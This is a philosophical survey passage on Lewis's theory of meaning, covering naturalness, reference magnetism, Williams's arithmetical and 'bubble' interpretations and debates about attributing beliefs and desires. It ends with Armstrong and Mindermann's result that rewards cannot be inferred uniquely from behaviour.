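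Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, points out that Lewis had said as early as 1975 that the best grammar determines what the parts of a sentence mean, so his constraint looks less like an ad hoc reply to Putnam. Lewis worried then that "best" only reflected our own ways of judging grammars, and natural properties later gave him a more objective standard. The constraint also helps to explain how linguists can find out what words mean. If simplicity is part of what makes a theory of meaning correct, they don't have to show separately that simple theories are true.

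The derivation gives a good reply to anyone who makes a rival interpretation by altering the ordinary one. Suppose "Billy" refers to the Taj Mahal and "the Taj Mahal" refers to Billy. To keep "Billy runs" true, we must let "runs" apply to the Taj Mahal. If the physical definition of running contains 5,000 connectives (words like "and", "or" and "not"), the obvious description of the new class needs those 5,000 and a few more for the swap. Williams accepts this reply but warns that it isn't guaranteed to work, because another description of the new class may be just as short, especially where the subject matter is symmetrical. For example, we can swap the two square roots of −1 throughout the algebra of complex numbers and every theorem remains true. He thinks a little indeterminacy of this sort might do no harm.

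### An interpretation about numbers

Williams then built a rival interpretation that doesn't start from the ordinary one. His argument, already in the 2005 draft of the paper, concerns the version of Lewis's view in *Putnam's Paradox*, where an interpretation fits if it makes our total theory true. Williams takes the total theory to be all the platitudes that people think too obvious to question, for example that someone who is hit hard will usually feel pain. He assumes that the platitudes are consistent and could all be true even if there were only finitely many things.

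The logician Leon Henkin proved in 1949 that every consistent theory is true on some interpretation, and his proof shows how to build one. Williams illustrates the method with a theory of just two sentences, "something is a dog" and "something is not a dog".

We first add a named example for each sentence, saying that Fido is a dog and Betsy is not. We then add more sentences, keeping the theory consistent, until it contains, for every sentence in its vocabulary, either that sentence or its negation. We group names together if the theory implies that they name the same thing, so "Fido" and "Betsy" go in separate groups. Finally, we choose a different object for each group. Any objects will do if there are enough of them, so we can let "Fido" refer to 0, "Betsy" refer to 1, and "dog" apply only to 0, which makes both original sentences true.

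If we do the same for the platitudes, we get an interpretation on which people talk only about the numbers from 0 to some large number. "Cat" applies to certain numbers on a list and "is on" applies to certain pairs of numbers, so a man who says his cat is on the mat is stating a fact about two numbers.

My theory of one cat and one mat also had odd interpretations, but they involved jumbles of spoons, clouds and halves of bridges, which take a long time to describe in physical terms. A list of numbers contains no physical terms. Since the platitudes require only finitely many things, we could in principle write out all the lists with some finite total number *m* of connectives, which would be enormous but wouldn't depend on what matter is made of.

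The length of the ordinary interpretation depends on how many levels of structure the world has. Suppose that quarks are the smallest things in our world, and imagine a second world that is just like ours from the quarks up, except that its quarks are made of something smaller. Lewis held that perfectly natural properties occur only at the bottom level, so in the second world we must replace every reference to a quark with a description of its parts, and the definition of "cat" gets longer. People there still accept the same platitudes, so the lists of numbers fit as well as before. If we keep adding levels, the ordinary interpretation will eventually need more than *m* connectives. Williams calls worlds beyond that point *Pythagorean*, after the ancient doctrine that all things are numbers.

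Some invented lengths show how the comparison changes. Suppose a language has 1,000 predicates, and each could apply to any of a million numbers. The lists then take at most 1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1 billion connectives. Suppose the ordinary definitions average 20,000 connectives each when quarks are the bottom level, and that each extra level makes them ten times as long.

| Levels below the quarks | Ordinary interpretation | Lists of numbers | Shorter interpretation |
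|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 1 billion | Ordinary |
| 1 | 200 million | 1 billion | Ordinary |
| 2 | 2 billion | 1 billion | Numbers |
| 3 | 20 billion | 1 billion | Numbers |

The interpretation that uses numbers might become the simpler one sooner than this, because a billion is only an upper limit. We can choose which numbers stand in for which things. If the first 400 stand in for the cats, we can replace a list of 400 entries with "less than 400".

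The argument works only for a fairly simple language in a sufficiently complicated world. The language must have a finite vocabulary, and its speakers must not be committed to there being infinitely many things. If they also talk about what might have happened, we need a separate set of lists for each possibility, so their platitudes must be compatible with there being only finitely many possibilities and a limit to how many things there could have been. The world must have perfectly natural properties only at its bottom level, and that level must be a long way down. Williams doesn't claim that the arithmetical interpretation would then be the simplest of all. A stranger one might be shorter still, but the ordinary interpretation would not be the simplest in either case.

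This is worse for Lewis than a tie. Putnam's argument threatened to show that nothing determines what "cat" refers to, whereas in a Pythagorean world Lewis's theory assigns the word the wrong referent. People there feed their cats and talk about them exactly as we do, but on his theory their word "cat" doesn't refer to cats, because their quarks have too many layers of parts. Williams says this "beggars belief". Lewis couldn't reply that simplicity is just a misleading guide in that world, since he took it to be part of what makes an interpretation correct.

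We might live in such a world. Nobody knows how long a physical definition of "cat" would be, and physicists may never be sure they have reached the bottom level. Williams concludes that on Lewis's view we wouldn't know what our words refer to, even if they referred to the right things.

### Objections to the comparison

The philosopher Timothy Bays raised an objection when Williams presented the paper at a workshop. The argument requires the platitudes to be compatible with there being only finitely many things, but it uses arithmetic to build the interpretation, and arithmetic implies that there are infinitely many numbers. Bays objected that we therefore can't apply the argument to our own language, because if we accept arithmetic, our total theory requires infinitely many things, and if we don't, we have no numbers to build the interpretation with. Williams replies in a footnote that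 we can still apply it to other people who have no opinion about whether numbers exist.

That reply is a big concession, because most English speakers who have been to school would say it is obvious that there is no largest number. If so, Williams's finite lists wouldn't fit our platitudes, and he would need another argument for his worry that we ourselves might refer to numbers.

In another footnote, he mentions Paul Bernays's result that we can carry out Henkin's construction within arithmetic. This suggests replacing the list with a finite formula for each word that defines which numbers the word applies to, even if there are infinitely many. The formulas would be long and very hard to use, but their length wouldn't depend on physics either. So the assumption that there are finitely many things seems to make the argument easier to follow without being essential to it.

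In *Lewisian Naturalness and a new Sceptical Challenge* (2021), the philosopher Matej Drobňák objects to the comparison itself. He agrees that the arithmetical interpretation would fit the platitudes however many levels there were below the quarks. But he says its degree of naturalness could change, because that depends on how we define the numbers in fundamental terms. If we can't define them in those terms, the interpretation has no degree of naturalness to compare.

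We could instead treat some mathematical notions as fundamental. Drobňák imagines that the arithmetical interpretation then needs 2,000 connectives and the ordinary one 2,500. He thinks it would be a mistake to call the first more natural, like comparing two high jumps when one was measured in centimetres and the other in inches. In his view, all candidates must be defined in terms of the same fundamental properties.

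The comparison with centimetres and inches seems wrong. We could write both interpretations in one language that has basic words for physics and for mathematics, and count connectives in the same way throughout. One definition would use mostly physical words and the other mostly mathematical ones, but definitions within physics also differ in this way. One may be mostly about mass and another mostly about distance, and Drobňák doesn't ask for an exchange rate between those. He has a stronger objection when he asks why mathematical notions should count as fundamental. Lewis looked to physics for the perfectly natural properties, and Williams simply assumes that mathematical words either are basic or have finite definitions that are the same length in every world.

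Drobňák also considers the possibility that numbers have to be defined in physical terms. Each number might then be defined by its role in a larger theory that also mentions physical things. He compares this to defining stress by its role in a biological theory, where the full definition has to include definitions of adrenaline, noradrenaline and cortisol. Definitions of this kind tend to be longer than direct ones because they contain many others. Every number would need such a definition, but only some ordinary properties would, so he infers that the ordinary interpretation is probably shorter.

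This may be a good reason not to use numbers, but Henkin's method works with any objects. Williams mentions atoms and fish. We could use things at the bottom level of the world, as long as there are enough of them and physics gives us short ways to tell them apart. "Cat" would then apply to a list of particles or points of space. That interpretation meets Drobňák's requirement, since it uses the same physical vocabulary as the ordinary one. It also needn't get much longer when we add another level, because we can choose new objects from the new bottom level.

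Drobňák's earlier paper, *Naturalness of Properties and Simplicity of Theories* (2019), raised a more general doubt. It argued that measuring simplicity in fundamental terms can't help us choose between theories that disagree about which properties are fundamental, and that we have no good reason to use this measure in the social sciences. Williams had a similar worry, that it would be strange if general relativity were simpler than the equations for animal populations just because an animal takes longer to define in physical terms. Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, suggests that this may not matter, because we usually compare two theories about the same subject. Two biological theories both need long definitions, so the extra length roughly cancels out.

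It doesn't cancel out for the arithmetical interpretation, because only one of the two competitors is about animals. The measure may work well enough for choosing between "green" and "grue" and still give absurd results when only one candidate is about ordinary things.

### Moving the natural properties, or changing the language

Williams considered three ways to keep the idea that some referents are better than others. One is to allow perfectly natural properties above the level of physics. Perhaps being gold or being a tiger is perfectly natural, because there are laws, causes and real similarities in chemistry and biology as well as in physics. If so, adding levels below the quarks wouldn't make the definition of "tiger" any longer.

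We would still have to define words like "shoe", "string" and "cruel" in terms of the sciences, and nobody knows whether those definitions would be shorter than lists of numbers. We would also need a reason to stop at biology. If psychology has its own natural properties, believing and desiring may be among them, and perhaps referring too. But Lewis wanted to explain these in terms of something else. If believing and desiring were already part of the world's basic structure, we wouldn't need naturalness to explain why a woman wants soup rather than a kangaroo.

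Another option is to give up on definitions and take it as a basic fact that some properties, such as green, are more natural than others, such as grue. But, as Williams explains, we need to rank whole interpretations, and each one assigns a property to every word. Suppose three interpretations of "rock", "tree" and "human" assign properties that rank as follows, with 1 for the most natural.

| Interpretation | "Rock" | "Tree" | "Human" |
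|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A does better than B on "rock" and "human", B does better than C on "rock" and "tree", and C does better than A on "tree" and "human". If the interpretation that wins on more words is better, then A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A, so none of them is best. Lengths avoid this problem because we can add them up, but bare comparisons don't tell us how much more natural one property is than another.

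Attributions of belief and desire face the same problem, since each assigns a person many contents. One attribution might give the woman with the soup a slightly odd belief and a natural desire, and another the reverse. We could know which belief and which desire is more natural and still not know which attribution is better overall.

Williams's remaining option is to keep using the length of definitions, but to measure it in the interpreter's own language. In English, "shoe" is a single word, so being a shoe is highly eligible whatever shoes are made of, and however many levels there are below quarks.

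But English also contains the words "refers" and "believes", so we would be using facts about meaning to explain meaning. Suppose also that the French used "vert" for slightly bluer shades than English speakers call "green". Their word should refer to those bluer shades, but green would count as more eligible because English has a short word for it. Williams also imagines people in a world made of ectoplasm, who might talk about properties that no English sentence can describe. Even the word "that" is a problem, since we could use it to point to any strange property and make that property maximally eligible.

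Williams suggests repairing English before we use it. We could remove confused terms and the words for meaning and belief, and add words for all the shades close to green. Or we could use the vocabulary of physics, chemistry and biology instead. He admits that any such choice is partly arbitrary. For example, whether being a spork is especially eligible might depend on whether we start with the English of 1900 or of 2000.

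Following the philosopher Hartry Field, Williams thinks we can accept some arbitrariness. If two accounts of reference disagree about what "Billy" refers to but give every whole sentence the same truth conditions, choosing between them may be like choosing which side of the road to drive on, where either choice works. Some conventions are still worse than others, such as a rule that made everyone change sides at midday.

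This defence is much less convincing for beliefs and desires. The two attributions in the soup example differ over whole thoughts, since the woman hopes for soup under one and for a kangaroo under the other. We can't treat that as a harmless choice of convention unless we accept that what she hopes for depends on which language we happen to pick.

### Beliefs and desires about numbers

Williams aimed his argument at a theory in which the only data are platitudes that have to come out true. Lewis's own theory of language starts from richer data, such as the convention among English speakers of saying "it is raining" only when they believe that it is raining. The sentence therefore has to be true in the situations where that belief is true, not just true today. Williams says he hasn't shown that this theory faces the same problem, though he doesn't think it's obvious that the theory avoids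 it.

Wolfgang Schwarz answers that Lewis's account excludes arithmetical interpretations before naturalness plays any part. That seems right, at least for Williams's lists. Whether the number 7 is on a certain list doesn't depend on the weather. To give "it is raining" the right truth conditions, we would need one list for rainy situations and another for dry ones. Specifying which situations are rainy would take a physical definition of rain, so the arithmetical interpretation would get longer with each new level of matter, just as the ordinary one does.

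The principles of fit play the same role for attitudes. Believing that 7 is on a list doesn't give anyone a reason to take an umbrella, so an attribution of such beliefs wouldn't be tied with the ordinary one, and no tie-breaker would be needed.

The problem could come back if beliefs are sentences in an inner language of the brain. Williams suggests that the total theory might then be all the inner sentences a person stably accepts. If an interpretation only has to make those sentences true, lists of numbers will work as well as they did for English. We would need a further requirement, such as Lewis's principle that experiences of round things should typically come from round things.

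Williams later saw this as a reason to start with thought rather than language. Nothing about the name "Aristotle" connects it to the man, but it seems to be no accident that squarish experiences represent squares. If we could first explain how people have beliefs about particular squares and about redness, we could use those beliefs to settle what the words in "that square is red" refer to, and there would be little room to swap in other referents. The hard part would then be explaining how people form beliefs about electrons, which they never experience.

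The argument about levels probably can't be applied directly to attitudes, because it needs contents that fit everything a person sees and does but whose physical descriptions don't get longer as we add levels. Seeing soup and leaving a kitchen are large-scale events, and any attribution that fits has to distinguish them from other such events. Its physical description will therefore also get longer as we add levels, so there will be no fixed length like *m* for the ordinary attribution to exceed.

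The ordinary attribution could still lose to a simpler one. In the soup example, we can keep the ordinary probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 but replace the utilities of 10 and 0 with 9 for both worlds. The expected utility is still 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 9 = 9, so she still leaves the kitchen. Whenever her evidence and behaviour are the same in several worlds, we can replace the utilities of those worlds with their probability-weighted average. She then makes the same choices as before, but cares only about what she will experience and do. This attribution needs one utility for each course of experience and action instead of one for each world, so it may well have a shorter description. If it does, and we choose the attribution with the shortest description, we have to say that a mother who sets aside money for her children to have after her death cares about setting it aside but not about what happens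 to them.

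## 2004 to 2023: Whether natural contents or reasonable ones do the work

Few people would accept an attribution on which a mother saves for her children but doesn't care whether they ever get the money. They might object that the attribution gives her thoughts an unnatural content, or that no sensible parent has such values. Lewis's principles of humanity allow both objections, and his readers disagree about which he was relying on. The difference matters a lot for desires, because someone can want something very strange that isn't at all gerrymandered.

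### A saucer of mud

Suppose Mary orders mushroom soup. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, points out that decision theory alone doesn't establish that she wants soup, since she might want a saucer of mud and believe that ordering soup is the way to get one. Lewis thought a basic desire for mud unintelligible, but natural properties don't explain why. As Schwarz says, a saucer of mud is hardly less natural than a saucer of mushroom soup. Both are wet mixtures of many ingredients, and a physical definition of either would be enormous.

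Fit helps a little, because Mary can see what the waiter brings. If she gets soup and orders it again the next day, she can hardly still believe that ordering soup gets her mud. But suppose instead she believes that each order of soup makes a saucer of mud appear on a distant planet, and that mud on distant planets is all she wants. Nothing she sees or does will count against this attribution. Lewis's limit on prior plausibility might rule out the belief, but the desire is still for a saucer of mud, and distance doesn't make that content less natural.

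Preferring natural contents could even make things worse. Lewis thought charge was probably perfectly natural, whereas happiness must have a very long physical definition. If the more natural of two contents is always the better candidate for desire, then more charge in a distant galaxy is a better candidate than happiness for its inhabitants. A defender of Lewis can reply that he used naturalness to exclude badly gerrymandered contents, not to rank the rest. That is probably the best reading of his 1994 paper, but mud, charge and happiness then all pass the test, and we need some other way to choose between them.

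Schwarz concludes that Lewis could have dropped naturalness without great damage. It is common sense to presume that people generally don't want mud, and that they don't believe soup turns into a kangaroo when nobody is looking. Lewis derived the second presumption from a general rule in favour of natural contents, but we could accept each presumption separately. Schwarz also doubts that the general rule is part of common sense, because we don't ordinarily seem to treat physics as the final authority on what people believe and want. A desire for soup that turns into a kangaroo is even more unusual than a desire for mud, so a presumption against unusual desires should exclude both.

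This is convincing for desires, but for beliefs a list of separate presumptions seems too short. There is a version of grue for every date after 2100, and nobody has an opinion about each one, so common sense must contain some general rule that excludes them all. The rule needn't mention physics, though, and Schwarz thinks our subjective sense of what is natural might be enough.

### Lewis on words and thoughts

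*Reference magnetism* is the view that, other things being equal, words or thoughts are about the more natural candidates. Stalnaker finds such a view in *Putnam's Paradox* and treats it as Lewis's main account of how we can think and talk about the world. On this account, the best interpretation need only make a person's total theory roughly true. If the whole theory had to be true, a single false belief would leave all her predicates without referents, and she would have no true beliefs.

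Stalnaker doubts that Lewis could apply this account to thought. The account requires a theory made up of sentences, with predicates to interpret, but Lewis refused to assume that people think in an inner language. He often assigned contents to a person's whole system of beliefs and desires, which has no separate predicates whose referents could be more or less natural.

Schwarz thinks the account fits Lewis's other work so badly that Lewis can't have believed it. It leaves out the conventions on which Lewis based his theory of language. It also fails for simple languages. People whose only sentences are "it's raining", "it's snowing" and "the sun is shining" can tell each other about the weather, but if a sentence only has to come out true, "it's raining" could mean almost anything that is true on a wet day.

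On this reading, Lewis was giving the best answer available on Putnam's terms, though he didn't believe it himself. He argued for something he didn't believe at least one other time, when he published an attack on one of his own theories under the name of his cat, Bruce LeCatt.

Frederique Janssen-Lauret and Fraser MacBride think Lewis meant what he wrote about reference magnetism. They say that the conventions he describes settle when whole sentences are true but not what single words refer to, and that he used magnetism to fill this gap. They also cite his letters, including one from 2001 in which he says that fairly determinate content of thought or language requires reference magnetism.

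Schwarz (2019), in *Lewis on magnetism*, replies that someone could combine conventions for sentences with natural referents for words, but that this wouldn't answer Putnam. Putnam had argued that an ideal theory couldn't be false, and a rule about words that didn't change any sentence's truth conditions couldn't make any of the theory's sentences false. Schwarz takes the letters to mean only that naturalness helps to settle what people think, and so indirectly what they say. He is less sure about a 1993 footnote, where Lewis writes that some things are by nature more eligible than others "to be referents or objects of thought". Schwarz had described this in a 2014 paper as a remark about thought alone, which he admits was wrong.

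The footnote makes it hard to believe that Lewis had no magnetist view of words. The two sides are closer on beliefs and desires, since both accept that he used naturalness to settle what people think, but they leave open how naturalness settles it.

### Natural for physics and natural for belief

Weatherson argues in *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* that naturalness matters only because it affects what it is reasonable to believe, and that we should credit people with reasonable beliefs where we can. Someone who has seen many green emeralds can reasonably believe that all emeralds are green, but not that they are all grue. On this reading, Lewis changed his theory of rationality in 1983, and his views about thought and language changed only as a consequence.

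Weatherson adds that a property can be natural for physics without being natural for learning from experience, and vice versa. We readily infer the colour of unseen things from a few samples, though colours are not central to the laws of nature. Being an electron is highly natural in physics, but someone who didn't know that would have no good reason to infer the mass of one electron from the mass of another.

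He argues that only the naturalness involved in learning matters for thought. Lewis held that we believe things by ascribing properties to ourselves, so to believe that all emeralds are green is to take oneself to be in a world where all emeralds are green. Everything in such a world has that property, including the cats and the oceans, so sharing it doesn't make things alike. The same is true of being in a world where all emeralds are grue, yet we would need far more evidence to reasonably believe we were in one. This argument works if naturalness is a matter of real similarity. It is weaker if we measure naturalness by length of definition, as Lewis also proposed, because "all emeralds are green" still has a shorter definition than "all emeralds are grue".

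As it stands, Weatherson's account doesn't extend to basic desires. With enough evidence, someone can reasonably believe that the emeralds she hasn't seen are green, but no amount of evidence would show in the same way that she should want soup for its own sake rather than mud. To decide which of those desires to attribute to her, we need standards for reasonable desire as well as reasonable belief.

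Elliott regards naturalness as mostly a distraction. The mud example is no problem on his reading, because Lewis's limit on basic desires is separate from his limit on gerrymandered contents. Elliott also objects to a model by Anandi Hattiangadi (2019) in which three voters rank the attributions, one by the person's evidence, one by her behaviour and one by naturalness. On that model, an attribution that fits worse could win because its contents are more natural. Elliott treats evidence and behaviour as parts of fit, and uses the principles of humanity mainly to choose among attributions that fit equally well.

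This gives naturalness a smaller role, but it relies heavily on a limit that Lewis barely described. He gave the example of the mud but didn't say what makes a basic desire intelligible.

### The bubble

Soup that turns into a kangaroo is an exotic example, but *Representational Scepticism* (Williams 2016) shows that similar changes can remove most of what we ordinarily take people to think about. In one example, Karl sees some banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end, and the notes fly up for him to catch. We would say that he wants to be rich and thinks he lives in a normal world. But perhaps he thinks that things behave normally only within a few hundred miles of him, and wants to be rich in a world like that. Either attribution explains why he hits the seesaw.

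Williams groups possible worlds into cells, so that Karl has the same immediate evidence and takes the same immediate actions in every world in a cell. These cells work like Lewis's groups of equivalent worlds. As in the soup example, we can move probability and utility around inside a cell without changing any choice, whatever evidence arrives, as long as the cell's overall probability and value stay the same.

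Lewis's swap is only one way to rearrange the inside of a cell. We can also put all the cell's probability on one world, spread it evenly, or leave undefined how the person divides it. For any world, Williams describes a twin that matches it in the small region containing Karl's evidence and actions and has nothing outside that region. We can therefore credit Karl with the belief that nothing exists outside the region, or with no opinions or preferences about what lies outside it.

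The size of the bubble depends on what counts as evidence and action. For someone in a windowless room, it may end at the walls. If the stars themselves are part of what a stargazer sees, it extends to the stars. If evidence consists only of sensations and actions only of efforts of will, the bubble shrinks to the person's own mind, and there is no fact about whether she ever thinks about physical objects. George Berkeley avoided this difficulty by denying that there are any non-mental objects.

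Lewis's version of the argument also depends on how people make decisions. On Jeffrey's decision theory, which the soup example used, we judge an act by how good we expect things to be given that we do it. Lewis preferred causal decision theory, on which we judge an act by what it would bring about. On that theory, an act is no better for being a sign of something good that it doesn't cause.

Suppose a woman receives a letter from a charity and never learns whether the charity is honest. Keeping her money is worth 6 to her. Giving it away is worth 10 if the charity is honest and 0 if the money is stolen. She thinks honest charities write more moving letters, so her giving would be a sign that the charity is honest. She assigns probability 0.4 to giving to an honest charity, 0.1 to giving to a thief, 0.1 to keeping the money from an honest charity and 0.4 to keeping it from a thief.

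Given that she gives, the chance of honesty is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Giving is therefore worth 8 on Jeffrey's theory, and she gives. On the causal theory, she must use the overall chance of honesty, 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. Giving is then worth only 5, and she keeps the money.

If we swap the probabilities and utilities of the two cases in which she gives, she hopes a thief gets the money. Giving is still worth 8 on Jeffrey's theory. But the overall chance of a thief is now 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so giving is also worth 8 on the causal theory, and she gives instead of keeping the money. The swapped attribution no longer fits, but it fits again if we also swap the two cases in which she keeps the money, because the overall chance of a thief is then 0.5 again.

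| Attribution | Giving, Jeffrey's theory | Giving, causal theory | Her choice on the causal theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hopes the charity is honest | 8 | 5 | Keep |
| Swapped only where she gives | 8 | 8 | Give |
| Swapped in all four cases | 8 | 5 | Keep |

Williams likewise finds that Lewis's original argument fails on the causal theory but can be generalised. Choosing a different decision theory therefore doesn't by itself remove the puzzle.

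Naturalness excludes some bubble beliefs. If Karl thinks that matter obeys one set of laws within a few hundred miles of him and another set beyond, his belief involves a boundary that marks no real difference. The belief that there is only a void beyond the boundary is harder to exclude, because although the boundary is still arbitrary, being empty is about as simple as a condition could be.

The attribution on which Karl has no attitudes to anything outside the bubble is even harder to exclude. It gives him no beliefs about distant things, so it gives him no gerrymandered ones. His remaining attitudes concern what he will see and do, and the ordinary attribution includes attitudes to those things too. Since a rule against unnatural contents only forbids certain thoughts, it can't require anyone to have thoughts about the stars, or a mother to care what happens after her death. To object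 to her indifference, we have to say that she has good reason to care.

### Making people reasonable

In *Normative Reference Magnets*, Williams (2018) builds his own account on such reasons. He distinguishes structural from substantive rationality. A person is structurally rational if her attitudes fit together: her degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, she updates them on her evidence, and she chooses the available act she most desires. If she started with strange enough beliefs, she could meet all these conditions and still conclude from an ordinary day that the world will explode tomorrow. She could also crave mud, or not care what happens to her on future Tuesdays.

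Substantive rationality concerns what in particular a person believes and wants. For Williams, it means responding to good reasons as one should. There is no good reason to want a saucer of mud for its own sake. The correct attribution is the one that makes the person as rational as possible, both structurally and substantively.

Natural properties then have no separate role in deciding between interpretations. If we should interpret people as thinking about green rather than grue, it is because beliefs about green are better responses to their evidence. Williams argues that the same explanation covers properties that matter for other reasons, such as being a person or being morally wrong.

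His main example is wrongness. Sally has a concept, W. She blames Harry for cheating in an exam when she judges that it is W and knows of no excuse, but she doesn't blame him for his tactical voting, which she judges is not W. Williams assumes that the best overall attribution makes this link between W and blame as reasonable as possible. A reasonable person would blame Harry directly for an act she judged wrong, but not for one she merely judged to produce less pleasure than it could have. W must therefore stand for wrongness or for something that entails it.

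It doesn't stand for something narrower either, such as deceiving people out of self-interest, so the remaining candidate is wrongness. A reasonable person wouldn't refrain from blaming Harry just because he hadn't deceived people for that reason, since he might have done wrong in another way.

The conclusion holds even if Sally is a utilitarian who thinks wrong acts are those that fail to maximise pleasure. If she is mistaken, her concept still stands for actual wrongness, but her theory of it is false. This explains how two societies with opposed moral theories can disagree instead of talking about different things.

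Dunaway and McPherson had tried in 2016 to explain the same fact by naturalness. They proposed that the basic properties of any serious science are perfectly natural, and that moral theory is such a science. Williams replies with a community of egoists who call an act wrong whenever it fails to serve the agent's interests. If self-interest is a basic notion in economics or psychology, it is as natural as wrongness, and it makes more of what the egoists say true. Their word "wrong" would then stand for failing to serve one's own interests, and they wouldn't disagree with us about morality. The same problem arose with mud and soup, since naturalness gives no reason to prefer one of two equally natural candidates.

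### Too much reason, and too many unknowns

Elliott denies that Lewis ever wanted to attribute as much rationality to people as possible. Lewis thought that common sense expects only near-enough rationality. Suppose a man buys a lottery ticket every week because he is bad at judging odds. We could make him seem more rational by saying that he enjoys the suspense, but common sense allows for people who misjudge odds.

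Williams's account doesn't always favour the interpretation that preserves a person's structural rationality. If a man walks into a downpour without his umbrella, we can preserve his by saying that he wanted to get soaked, but he had no good reason to want that. An interpreter must therefore weigh a pointless desire against a lapse of memory. Lewis's more modest standard requires the same comparison, and neither philosopher explains how to make it.

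Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, object to the whole method of working out attitudes from evidence and behaviour. According to Elliott, they argue that Lewis needs a guarantee that exactly one attribution will satisfy his constraints, and that he looked for it in a theorem of Bolker and Jeffrey. The theorem shows that if a person's preferences meet certain conditions, there are probabilities and utilities that account for all her preferences. But one condition is that she has preferences over uncountably many propositions, and no human being could plausibly have that many preferences.

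Elliott answers that this is a condition of Jeffrey's theorem and not of his decision theory. Someone with preferences among just three options can still choose the one with the highest expected utility. Elliott also denies that, for Lewis, preferences alone had to settle beliefs and desires, since Lewis added constraints on evidence and on what it is reasonable to believe and want. Lewis also accepted some indeterminacy, so he didn't need to guarantee that only one attribution would survive.

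Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also describe Lewis's interpreter as inferring Karl's preferences from his choices. Elliott thinks this step would fail, because changing someone's options can change his beliefs. Suppose a man prefers soup to salad, and salad to steak. We might test the second preference by taking soup off the menu. But if he takes its absence as a sign that the kitchen has run out of fresh vegetables, he may order the steak. We would then learn little from his choice about what he preferred when soup was available. Lewis's principle of fit avoids this problem because it concerns what the man would do after each course of evidence, with his beliefs updated accordingly.

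Their charge of circularity is more serious. People sometimes see what they expect to see, so we can't always settle what Karl experiences before we know what he believes. The same is true of his options, because he may doubt that he can do something he is able to do. Elliott replies that we should settle experiences, options, beliefs and desires together. Lewis's principle about experiences of round things already works this way, since it mentions both what causes these experiences and what beliefs they lead to.

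Elliott discusses a case from Williams's book *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020). An *option-fatalist* is always certain that the act she actually does is the only one open to her. That act is then trivially the best of her options, so we could explain any behaviour by calling the person an option-fatalist. Elliott excludes the attribution because nobody with reasonable starting beliefs and a normal life would come to believe this. Williams can't easily say the same, because his theory fixes a person's options before her beliefs. He needs a separate account of options, which Elliott thinks is unlikely to succeed and unnecessary.

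Settling everything together removes the circle, much as we can solve several equations at once when we can't solve them one at a time. But it also adds unknowns, because we can now vary what Karl experiences and what he thinks he can do, as well as what he believes and wants. More attributions may then fit, which would leave us more ties to break with the principles of humanity.

### What is worth wanting

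Williams's account presupposes facts about what people have reason to want. He acknowledges that his premises about reasons are disputable. For the sake of the example, he assumes that acts are wrong when they violate Kant's categorical imperative, though he thinks the argument would work with a different moral theory. If there were no facts about what is more worth wanting, his account would give no grounds for ruling out a craving for mud. Lewis's account could still rule it out, because common sense may include a presumption that nobody craves mud, whether or not there are such facts.

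Some philosophers, including Peter Railton and Richard Boyd, hold that moral reasons depend on people's aims. Williams says his argument about wrongness would then apply only to people with the relevant aim. But we have to know that someone has the aim before we can use it to interpret her, and her aims may be what is in doubt. Anyone who thinks that all reasons depend on desires therefore can't use reasons to settle what a person's most basic desires are.

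The two accounts can also disagree about particular people. Suppose a man leaves his estranged son out of his will. He may hope that his son will be ruined, or that his son will learn to manage alone. If each hope is paired with suitable beliefs about what the will would bring about, both attributions can fit everything he ever sees or does, and everything he would have done had his life gone differently. Williams's account favours the kinder hope if a father has better reason to have it. Lewis's could favour the spiteful one, if common sense would lead us to expect spite from a man with his history. Lewis's verdict seems more believable here, since people can hope for things they have no good reason to want.

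On Williams's account, someone who wants to learn what is worth wanting from what people want must already know part of the answer. She could start from cases that nobody disputes, such as whether mud is worth wanting, and use them to interpret people on other matters. But where the evidence fits two sets of values and people dispute which is better, she would have to make a *normative assumption* about what counts as a value or a mistake, because observation alone does not supply one.

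## 2017 to 2019: The simplest split of a policy into planner and reward

Economists and computer scientists often infer what people want from what they do, so they need a normative assumption too. Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both fields assume people act to maximise an expected reward. In one project they describe, researchers used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Computer scientists call this method *inverse reinforcement learning*. If a driver always takes the coast road, the method infers that she prefers it, although she may have forgotten about the motorway.

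In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what we could learn if we dropped this assumption and tried to infer a person's planner and reward together. They published a revised version as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Their main claim is that Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations, can't tell us what an irrational person values and probably favours the wrong answer.

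### Any reward can go with any policy

In their model, a person faces situations and chooses from a finite set of acts. A reward *R* gives each act in each situation a number from −1 to 1, and a policy π picks one act for each situation. The pair (*p*, *R*) is a split of π if the planner *p* turns *R* into π, written *p*(*R*) = π. A situation can include everything that has happened to the person so far, so the model covers people who learn. The observer knows the whole policy from the start, so gains nothing by watching for longer.

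By Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π for every reward. Also by the theorem, any planner that returns π for at least one reward can be paired with that reward. Knowing the policy therefore excludes only the planners that never return π.

Researchers already knew of two milder problems with inferring a reward from behaviour. First, adding a constant to a reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which acts are best, but the resulting rewards all represent the same preferences. Second, a person's behaviour in one environment may fit several rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere, but we can narrow these down by observing her in more environments. Neither response solves the problem in Theorem 1, because the planner in the proof can match her behaviour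 in any number of environments.

Armstrong and Mindermann discuss a model in which Owain Evans and colleagues inferred both preferences and planning flaws. Simulated people walked around a grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Some were noisy planners, and others strayed from their long-term plans when a doughnut shop was nearby. The method worked fairly well, but it considered only six planners, none of which systematically worked against the person's own reward. Even with so few planners, some results were of the form "either her choices are very noisy, or she fails to foresee her own temptation". Behaviour can rule out some combinations of planner and reward without ruling out any reward on its own.

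### The worst case

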